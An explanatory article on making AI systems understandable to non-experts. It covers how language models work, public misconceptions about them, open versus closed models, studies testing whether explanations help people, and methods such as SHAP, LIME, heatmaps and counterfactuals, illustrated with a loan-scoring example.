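# Transparency of AI systems to non-experts: explanations, interpretability and audit tools for data, energy and bias

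## What non-experts need to know about an AI system

The transparency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the degree to which people can find out how it works, what went into it and what effects it has. Computer scientists have worked on transparency since at least the 1970s, when MYCIN, an experimental program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Most current systems have no such rules, and most people who deal with them have no training in machine learning. These non-experts, or lay people, include users, people the systems make decisions about, and citizens in general.

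The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "algorithmic transparency" as the degree to which people can know the factors behind an output. These factors include the model's inner workings, its training data, the parts of the input that mattered and the decisions it would have made in other circumstances. The report uses a separate term, "institutional transparency", for what organisations disclose publicly. Few lay people need all of this information. They need the parts that bear on what they have to decide, though what they can get depends on how the system works and who controls it.

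### What a trained model is

A model is a program that takes an input and calculates an output. Today's chatbots use a type of model called a neural network, which calculates its output through layers of small connected units. Each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and passes on the total after a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Most of the network's calculation is this step repeated an enormous number of times.

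Developers don't choose a model's weights directly but use a training program to find them. For a language model, they first cut a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a run of tokens and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then calculates a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39; at 0.5 it falls to about 0.69. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and human ratings, so that it answers a question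 instead of merely continuing the text. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so it is not a removable filter on a neutral core.

Inference means using the finished model. The user's text goes in as tokens, and each layer calculates a new list of numbers, called activations, from the layer before. The activations differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed. The last layer gives the probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so a 300-token answer takes roughly 300 rounds. This choice usually involves some chance, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers. Some models also write out long working, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

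A chatbot includes more than a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. Companies commonly add filters, hidden instructions and a store of notes from earlier chats. If a chatbot remembers a user's name from last week, the name is most likely in that store, because the model's weights did not change in the meantime.

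Many people misunderstand how chatbots produce answers. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalysed an August 2025 poll of 2,301 American adults by the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research. It found that 45% thought a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% picked the right description, that it guesses which words should come next from learned patterns, and regular users did no better (27%). A third thought that programmers wrote the rules for how it writes. The database belief is understandable, since many products do fetch web pages and put them into the model's input. But even then the model generates its answer token by token, and invented facts appear in the same confident prose as true ones.

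Using AI does not seem to fix this either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents also judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and averaged 48% correct, when random guessing would average 50%. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

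### Readable models and black boxes

Suppose a lender decides on small loans with a points table. Applicants get two points for each year in their present job and one point for each thousand of income, and lose ten for each missed payment in the past year. The lender approves anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant with three years in her job, an income of 42,000 and one missed payment scores 6 + 42 − 10 = 38, so the lender refuses her. She can see that the missed payment lost her ten points and that one more year in the job would have been enough.

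A small neural network could use the same three figures with a hundred units in its first layer. Each unit calculates its own weighted sum of the figures, so the first layer alone has 300 weights. No single weight shows the effect of missed payments, because that effect is spread across all hundred units. It also depends on the applicant's income and job, because a unit passes on nothing when its sum is below zero. Seeing every weight would therefore not help the applicant understand the lender's decision.

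Large models have too many parameters, the learned numbers that include the weights, for a person to read. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion, which made it the largest openly released model as of July 2026. Reading them at one per second would take about 89,000 years. Developers don't understand these models much better than the public does. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

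A lender can explain a model's decision in two ways. It can use a model simple enough to read, in which case the explanation is the calculation itself. Or it can use a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, and apply a separate method afterwards to explain the output. Such a method might set the applicant's missed payments to zero and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. The resulting explanation may be poor, so its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what drove the output, needs checking.

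A readable model is probably often the right choice for loan decisions, but a points table with 400 lines is readable only in principle, and even a short one may leave an applicant unsure what to do next. *GFGE* (2026), a paper proposing a common framework for explanation methods, argues more generally that neither a transparent model nor a plausible explanation after the fact automatically meets the recipient's needs. Chatbot users do not have the option of a readable model, because chatbots run on neural networks.

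### Three people with something to decide

The refused applicant has to choose between contesting the decision and changing whatever counted against her before applying again. To choose, she needs to know which factors counted, whether the lender had her figures right and what would have changed the result. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on the design of explanations, sorts audiences by their goals. Developers need detailed and technically faithful explanations to debug a model, while other people need explanations accessible enough to give them recourse, a practical way to challenge or reverse the outcome.

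Unlike someone who is the subject of a decision, a man who asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together has to decide for himself whether to rely on the answer or call a pharmacist. Some sign of how likely that particular answer is to be wrong would help him most. A fluent paragraph about how the two drugs interact may or may not be such a sign.

A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils decides for hundreds of other people before the chatbot has answered any of them, so an explanation of a single answer is of little use to it. The school needs to know how often the chatbot makes mistakes in the subjects taught there, whether it works worse for pupils who are still learning the language, what happens to their data, and perhaps how much energy it uses. A citizen deciding which uses of AI to permit is in much the same position. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten respondents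 would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or college admission, and between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, did not want AI used for it at all. Support for disclosure was higher, with 76% wanting companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers and 77% wanting schools to disclose when it evaluates students.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that no single company report will satisfy all readers, because some care about the model, some about the whole system and some about the corporation. For example, a school governor may not understand a benchmark score that is useful to a researcher. Both authors have professional ties to Partnership on AI, which publishes disclosure recommendations, but their argument hardly depends on those ties.

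### Four things that go by the name of transparency

What these people ask for falls into four kinds:

- the reasons for one output, such as why the lender refused this applicant;
- the mechanism, the calculation inside the model that produced the output;
- facts about how the developer built the system and how it runs, including the training data and the energy;
- measured effects on groups, that is, whether the system approves some people more often than others or gives them better answers. This is the usual subject of debates about bias.

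Even full information of one kind does not supply the others. With the points table, the applicant has the reasons and the entire mechanism. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts and approves 600 from one and 300 from the other. Every refusal letter can be accurate, but an applicant who reads only her own could not discover the gap. Nor could any of the 1,100 refused applicants learn from the two approval rates why they were refused. Neither the table nor the rates would reveal where the ten-point penalty came from. It might be based on loans made twenty years ago to quite different people.

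Facts about how a system was built are just as separate. A complete list of the training texts would not show what calculation the network learned to perform, and Lin notes that developers can train one base model further in different ways to produce models that behave differently. Someone with all of a model's weights could not work out from them how much electricity the training took. That figure is in the developer's records, and outsiders have access to it only while the developer publishes it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use in 2024 (between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours) but not in 2025.

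### Open-weight models and closed services

An AI system can be hard for outsiders to understand because it is complex or because it is secret, and either problem can occur without the other. A bank may score applicants with a simple points table but not let them see it. The developer of Kimi K3 let anyone download the model's weights, but nobody can understand how the model works by reading them.

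Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access to AI models, from least to most open. Outsiders cannot use some models at all. They can use others only through an app, or through an interface (an API) that lets a customer's own software send requests. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. A few releases also include the training data and code, which "open source" strictly requires, but most models labelled open source are only open-weight.

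Outsiders can only enter questions into a closed service and see its outputs. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even most current third-party evaluations typically have only this "black-box" access. It is enough for some purposes. For example, a single dangerous answer about two medicines proves that a chatbot can give one. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) accepts closed models for this sort of existence proof but explains why most other conclusions drawn from them are shaky.

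One difficulty is that AI products change, sometimes without an announcement. Scores on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. A school that tries out a chatbot in June may be using a different version in September. Users also can't tell whether a good or bad answer comes from the model itself or from hidden instructions, filters or web search that the company has added.

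Closed services also withhold numbers that would matter to the man with the two medicines. Michaelov and colleagues use medical diagnosis as their example. Most methods for estimating a model's confidence use the probabilities it assigned to its possible outputs, and a closed chat service does not show them. The user can ask the chatbot how sure it is, but the percentage it produces is also generated text and is not guaranteed to reflect those probabilities.

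Published weights remove some of these limits and leave others in place.

| What an outsider wants to know | Closed service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one output | Change the input and compare the outputs | The same, plus the probability of every possible next token |
| Mechanism | Out of reach | Open to study, though some questions also need the training data or code |
| How the developer built it and how it runs | Whatever the company publishes | Size, design and the energy of running it on one's own machine; training data and training energy still depend on the company |
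| Effects on groups | Test the product as it stands that day | Test a fixed version, without the company's surrounding product |

The last row has a further gap for systems that make decisions. A tester can run invented applicants through a lender's model but needs the lender's files to see whom the lender actually approved.

Open weights are also an unreliable sign of how much else a company discloses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of disclosure, and the average was 41. Open-weight developers did better than closed ones overall, but the lead comes from two companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Companies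 that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed considerably more than those that also sell to consumers, which may matter to a school that can choose its supplier.

Lay people benefit from open weights mostly indirectly, through the work of outside researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists what these researchers can do with the weights, including checking a model for biases and comparing the developer's claims with its actual behaviour. A school cannot easily do this itself. Even at one byte per number, Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any laptop, so the school would need a university group or a consumer organisation to run the tests. Its teachers and pupils can still contribute, because users often come across behaviour that never appears in controlled testing, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026).

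## Testing whether a person understands a system

A lender can send a refused applicant an accurate explanation without helping her understand the decision. She may misread it, or read it correctly and still not know what the lender would do with her next application. The most direct way to test whether people understand a system is to have them predict what it will do. An explanation passes this test if people who have studied it predict better than similar people who have not.

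Being able to predict a system's behavior is a modest standard for understanding it. Someone who meets it may still follow the system's advice when it is wrong, which requires a different experiment to test. But if an explanation doesn't improve people's predictions, they have probably learned little about the system from it.

### Four measures of understanding

The examples in this table use the points system of the lender described earlier, with approval at 40 points.

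| Measure | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation: predicting the output for a new case | An applicant has five years in the job, an income of 38,000 and no missed payments. Will the lender approve? (10 points for the job and 38 for the income make 48, so yes) | Whether people can apply what they learned to cases they have not seen | Why they were right, since a shortcut may work as well as the real rule |
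| Predicting the effect of a changed input | The refused applicant had 38 points. Would an income of 43,000 have been enough? (39 points, so no) | Whether people know what a factor does, which matters most to someone who wants to reapply | Anything about the factors that the question leaves out |
| Stating the rule in words | How does the lender decide? | False beliefs, for example that the lender looks at postcodes | Knowledge that people can use but cannot put into words |
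| Rating one's own understanding | Do you agree that you understand how the lender decides? | Whether people feel confident or lost | Whether they are right |

People can score well on forward simulation without understanding the system. If the lender approves nine applicants in ten and the test cases have the same mix, a person who always answers "approved" gets 90%. A good test therefore has equal numbers of each output, so that guessing scores about 50%. People may also know the correct answer already. Anyone who can tell a cat from a dog can predict an accurate pet classifier's output from the photograph, so the test needs either cases that the system gets wrong or a subject that participants know nothing about. And if participants can see the explanation during the test, it may reveal the output.

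The test has to be coarser for chatbots. Nobody can predict the exact words of an answer when the software picks tokens partly by chance, but people can predict whether the answer will be correct or whether the chatbot will refuse.

### An experiment with explanations of known quality

It is hard to study how faithful an explanation has to be, because nobody knows for certain what drove a real model's output. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by using a fictional AI. They told 200 people that it sorted wavy curves into Class A and Class B. A program had drawn each curve by adding a random wiggle to one planted feature, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B. The feature took up 15% of the curve's length and could be anywhere along it. The wiggle had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not find the planted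 one by eye.

The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the part of the curve that supposedly mattered to the AI. It copied the look of a feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input influences the output. A correct heatmap covered the planted feature but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants still had to look at the curve underneath to work out the rule.

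The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group got fully correct heatmaps. For the others, the researchers slid the coloured region sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the feature. Everyone first did 20 training trials, predicting the class and seeing the AI's answer each time. They then did 20 test trials with heatmaps but no answers. Half the curves belonged to each class, so someone guessing would get about 10 out of 20 right.

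| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy in the test | Right answers out of 20 | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 13.8 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 12.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 10.9 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 10.5 | 2 of 48 |

When explanations were 70% correct instead of fully correct, people gave nearly three fewer right answers, losing most of their gain over guessing. Reducing correctness further, to 55%, made no meaningful difference, presumably because little of that gain remained. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with both a loss of three answers and no loss. This uncertainty is a problem because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much, and nobody knows where they fall on the scale.

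The averages don't show how unevenly people learned. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 answers right, which would happen about once in 170 attempts by guessing. Many of the others stayed close to 10. Correct explanations therefore worked well for some people and hardly at all for others, and the experiment does not show why. Worse heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned, and nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 answers right.

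Only 12 of those 23 good predictors could say afterwards that the AI used local peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned a trick for reading the heatmap without grasping the rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words. Baer and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities with one written question. The opposite mismatch occurred in the 85% group, where 17 people named the rule but only eight of them got 16 or more answers right.

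Self-ratings were the least reliable measure. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With 70% correct heatmaps, 40% still agreed, and with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% did, even though both groups barely did better than guessing. Ratings correlated moderately with test scores in the fully correct group and mostly not at all in the others. In practice, people who receive an explanation can't check whether it is correct, so they also can't tell whether their sense of understanding is reliable.

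The experiment has limits. It used synthetic curves and a simulated AI that always followed one simple rule, and all participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The only explanations were heatmaps, so the percentages may not apply to a letter from a lender or a chatbot's account of itself. Every group received an explanation, so the results can't show whether a 55% correct heatmap was useless or worse than no explanation.

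### Earlier tests on real image models

Five years earlier, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran forward simulation on real models and included the missing comparison group. They recruited 1,150 people online for tasks with three image classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves into two plant families that look similar to non-botanists. The third confused red foxes with kit foxes, and people had to work out when it would be wrong.

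Participants studied five images, each shown with the model's output and a heatmap, then predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps. They did this three times. A baseline group never saw a heatmap. A control group saw dummy heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model. This control matters because any colourful overlay might make people pay more attention.

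In the last round of the husky task, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 63% of outputs, and people with heatmaps from the best of six methods predicted 84%. On the leaves the gain was smaller, from 79% to 86% at best, and a different method scored best overall. On the foxes no method was reliably better than no explanation. The dummy heatmaps lowered scores slightly on the huskies and clearly on the foxes. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none, although on the leaves the dummy group did slightly better than the baseline group.

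They think the heatmaps failed with the foxes because a heatmap shows which part of an image the model used, but not which feature of that part. If the model is relying on snow, a patch of colour over the background makes that clear, but a patch over a fox's ear doesn't show whether the model used the ear's shape, size or colour.

Instead of testing people, developers often score a heatmap by removing the pixels it marks as important and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. A big fall suggests that the heatmap is faithful. In the same experiment, these scores did not predict which methods helped people, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. Together with the curves experiment, this suggests that an explanation must be fairly faithful to be useful, but that a better faithfulness score alone is not evidence that people will understand more. The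 heatmap methods and models are now old, so the 2021 results are mainly useful as a pattern for designing tests.

### Why people think they understand

Psychologists had found the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do long before explainable AI became a field. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. Next, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

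People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain how things work. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with Cook, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman said that people had started out around the middle of the scale and then mostly could not explain even simple objects. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the effect again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people.

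One likely cause is that people confuse being able to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks "How does this work?" while pairing a phone with a speaker, and wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. People can easily confuse the two with chatbots, since anyone can use one within a minute. This would fit the Rutgers survey, in which most daily users said they understood the basics of AI but did no better than guessing on statements about it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. If so, the illusion would grow as answers become easier to get.

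The format of an explanation can also change how well people feel they understand a system without changing how well they actually understand it. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) showed 200 people a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for individual words. It handles negation badly, so it labelled "Wasn't good..." as positive. After 20 examples, participants predicted its output for new sentences and then rated how predictable they found it. People who saw the word scores as a heatmap felt better able to predict the program than people who saw them as a bar chart, but the format made no detectable difference to how often they were right.

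When the researchers added random noise to the word scores, people's predictions got clearly worse, but their ratings did not change. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the illusion of explanatory depth is the cause, because everyone has an opinion on whether a restaurant review is positive and can mistake that opinion for knowledge of the program. In a separate study with coloured shapes, where people had no such opinions, ratings rose and fell with how predictable the system was.

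Self-ratings still have some value. In the restaurant study they barely correlated with correct predictions (.05), but once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did predict it somewhat better. People who trusted it more did worse. Ratings may be worth collecting to find people who feel lost or overconfident, if there is a prediction test to compare them with.

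### Reading too much into a correct explanation

People can also understand everything in an explanation and still read into it things that aren't there. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) with 200 people, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease. The researchers used only simple, readable models, so every explanation matched its model exactly and any mistake came from the reader.

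Each participant saw four types of explanation. For each type, they judged one statement that the explanation could confirm or refute and one that it could not, choosing from "true", "false" and "cannot infer from the explanation". For example, a bar chart showed how important glucose, insulin and other measurements were to the model overall, and participants judged whether a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars show how much each measurement matters but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk.

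| Explanation | Correct on what it contained |
|---|---|
| Chart of how the prediction changes as two measurements vary | 85% |
| Bar chart of each measurement's importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation: a change that would have altered the result | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or a formula | 50% |

People did far worse on the statements that the explanation could not settle. Even with the counterfactual explanation, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not tell. The two charts that people found easiest to understand were among the most misleading in this respect. For the bar chart and the model itself, people who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than people who correctly drew none. Each figure depends on a single question, so its exact size partly reflects the wording, but the gap appeared for all four types.

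The last row of the table is relevant to the lender with the points system. Half of these participants misjudged a statement about a readable model that was in front of them, even though such a model is the most complete explanation there is. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits next to it, for instance that the bars do not show direction, but they did not test whether this helps.

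### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The researchers read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, included such a test.

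The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but not "user study", a very common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery and have no lay audience to test. The 0.7% figure therefore seems too low to quote as a measurement, but most explanation methods still appear to reach the public without anyone having checked that people understand them.

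Cost is a weak excuse for not running user tests of methods meant for the general public. Baer and colleagues paid 200 participants £3 each, or £600 before fees, and Colin and colleagues estimated that testing one more method on one task costs about $50. Participants are much harder to recruit when a method is meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots.

### Running a test with lay people

A consumer organisation or a university group could test a lender's or a chatbot company's explanation as follows.

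1. Write down what people should be able to predict afterwards. For refused applicants this might be which changes would get them approved.
2. Recruit people like those who will receive the explanation, and nobody who helped to make it. Fifty per group was slightly too few to settle the comparison between 100% and 85% correct heatmaps, so a hundred would be safer.
3. Randomly give one group the real explanation, one group no explanation and one group a dummy that looks similar but carries no information about the system.
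4. Show everyone about 20 cases with the system's outputs, including some that it got wrong.
5. Have them predict the outputs for 20 new cases, half of each kind, without feedback. Take the explanation away first if it could reveal the output.
6. Add a few questions about changed inputs, and at least one that the explanation cannot answer, with "cannot tell" among the options every time.
7. Ask for the rule in words, and only then for a rating of their own understanding.
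8. Compare how many people in each group did well, not just the averages. About one guesser in four gets 12 or more out of 20, but only one in fifty gets 15 or more.

When a company claims that users understand its explanations, readers can check its tests for the faults that Suh and colleagues found in published ones. Some researchers had only asked people whether they thought the system was explainable, yes or no. Others had compared their explanation with one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic, so almost any explanation would have done better. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, several relied on two or three experts, and many used students in place of the system's intended professional users. Papers often did not disclose whether the participants knew the researchers.

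## Explaining a single decision

A lender has to choose what kind of explanation to produce before it can test one on applicants. The common kinds answer different questions, so two correct explanations of the same refusal can give the applicant different ideas of what to do.

A hypothetical lender uses a black-box model to calculate a score from income and debt alone, and approves applicants who score at least 0.50. It compares applicants with a reference applicant, who has a typical income and debt and scores exactly 0.50. A woman whose income and debt are both above these typical values applies for a loan. The lender can run the model on her figures, on the typical figures, and on mixtures of the two, such as her income with the typical debt.

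| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 0.50 |
| Hers | Typical | 0.60 |
| Typical | Hers | 0.40 |
| Hers | Hers | 0.30 |

With both of her own figures she scores 0.30, and the lender refuses her. Her income raises the score when the debt is typical (from 0.50 to 0.60) but lowers it when the debt is hers (from 0.40 to 0.30). Perhaps the model learned from old loans that high earners with large debts often failed to repay. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one input depends on another, and interactions are a large part of why decisions are hard to explain.

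| Kind of explanation | Question it answers | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How much did each factor add to the score or take from it, compared with a reference? | An analyst wants to divide up the whole score and can defend the choice of reference |
| Local approximation (LIME) | Which few factors matter most in cases close to this one? | Someone can only query the model and wants a short list, for example of words in a text |
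| Heatmap | Which part of the image influenced the output? | Someone suspects that an image model relies on the wrong thing, such as the background |
| Counterfactual | What would have had to differ for another result? | The person wants to reapply, or to check whether a wrong figure caused the refusal |
| Similar past cases | What happened to people like this one? | The reader can judge the similarity unaided |
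| Readable model | What is the whole rule? | There are few inputs, they mean something to people, and a lot depends on the result |

### Dividing up the score with Shapley values

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now probably the best-known form of feature attribution. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In the loan example, the formula splits the gap between the reference score and the applicant's score into one part attributed to income and another attributed to debt.

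SHAP starts from the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's figures one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. These changes depend on the order of the swaps, so SHAP averages them over every possible order.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
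| Average (Shapley value) | 0 | −0.20 |

The general formula for factor *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

Here *F* is the set of all factors, *S* is a group of factors already swapped in, and *f(S)* is the score once they are swapped in. The square bracket is the change in the score from adding factor *i*. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. With two factors, this fraction is always one half, which gives the averages in the table.

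The values add up to the applicant's score (0.50 + 0 − 0.20 = 0.30), a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They also require that a factor missing from the input gets no credit, and that a factor's value does not fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that only one way of dividing the score meets all three conditions, which explains much of the method's appeal.

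A real lender uses more factors, and 20 factors make more than a million combinations, so the software works from a sample. It also needs a way to score an applicant "without income", since most models cannot run with a blank. SHAP fills the blank with values from other people and averages the scores. In practice it often treats the factors as independent, so it may score combinations of values that no real applicant has, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.

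Suppose the lender now writes to the applicant: "Income: 0. Debt: −0.20." Her income moved the score by 0.10 in both orders, up in one and down in the other, but she will naturally conclude from the zero that it made no difference. With a typical debt, the model would give her 0.60, but she might add back the 0.20 and expect 0.50, exactly the pass mark. Both figures are correct averages over the two orders, but neither is the effect of changing her income or debt alone.

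### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME a year before SHAP. The idea is that even a very complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. LIME works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
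3. Give each copy a weight, larger for copies that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple formula to the outputs that adds up a few factors, paying most attention to the copies with large weights.
5. Report the numbers in that formula as the explanation.

The loan example has only four versions to use. Suppose each swapped figure halves a version's weight, so that the real applicant counts 1, the two mixtures ½ each and the reference applicant ¼. The best-fitting formula then gives −0.03 for income and −0.23 for debt, and puts her score at 0.32 instead of 0.30. Equal weights would give 0 and −0.20, the same as SHAP. If the weights fell off very steeply, the values would approach −0.10 and −0.30. So the formula can give income no effect or a clear negative one, depending on a setting that the applicant will not be told about. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) makes the wider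 point that LIME explanations have several sources of uncertainty, which users should not overlook.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged other limits. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no patch of the picture explains why. If a model is highly irregular even close to the case being explained, a simple formula may not fit it.

LIME is most useful for finding absurd reasons, which people can recognise without knowing their exact weight. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of its test posts right. One of the words behind its outputs was "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

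### Heatmaps and whether they depend on the model

If the lender's model read a scan of the applicant's bank statement, the lender could explain the score with a heatmap. Most heatmap methods start from the gradient, which is how much the output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients at steps between a blank image and the real one. GradCAM uses a late layer of the network, so it marks coarse regions. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values while tracing the output back to the pixels, which makes crisp, attractive pictures.

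*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed with two tests that a heatmap's visual appeal is a poor guide to whether it reflects what a network has learned. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on the learning should change. The second test trained a network on images with shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

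The gradient and GradCAM maps changed when parts of the network were made random, as they should. Guided Backpropagation gave almost the same picture however much of the network was random. In the Integrated Gradients maps, the positive and negative values became scrambled, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, made pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

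Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of photographs could have caused some of these failures. When a picture contains one centred object, a sensible map marks that object, but the map of an untrained network may mark it too. They put two objects side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network on labels that depended only on the espresso. The Guided Backpropagation map marked only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one, so the method passed the test.

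The objection seems right about that one method, and it makes heatmaps in general harder to vouch for. Yona and Greenfeld still accept that a heatmap must depend on the model. But if good and bad methods can both pass the test, it can't distinguish them, and a lender that reports a pass has shown very little. Even if a heatmap accurately marked the part of the bank statement the model relied on, people would still have to guess what about that part mattered, as Colin and colleagues found with images of foxes.

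### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

The refused applicant can get a more useful answer from the same four scores: "If your debt had been at the typical level, you would have scored 0.60 and we would have approved you." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) and argued that people can use them to understand a decision, contest it or change the next one without learning how the model works.

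To find a counterfactual, the software leaves the model alone and searches for a changed input, *x′*, that makes two quantities small at once:

$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The first part is the gap between the new score and the target score *y′*. The second is the distance between the real applicant *x* and the changed one. The software raises λ step by step until the new score is close enough to *y′*.

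The choice of distance strongly affects the suggestions. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a plain distance, one suggestion included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. They got sensible suggestions by dividing each change by how much that factor normally varies between people, then adding up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. This method tends to change only a few factors, so the result fits in a sentence.

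For the loan, changing only the income to the typical level gives 0.40, another refusal, while changing only the debt gives 0.60, an approval. So the statement about debt is true, and the applicant can act on it, which she could not safely do with the Shapley values. She may not need to reduce her debt all the way to the typical level. If the score rises evenly as her debt falls, two thirds of that reduction would bring the score to 0.50, but the lender would have to run the model on intermediate values to check.

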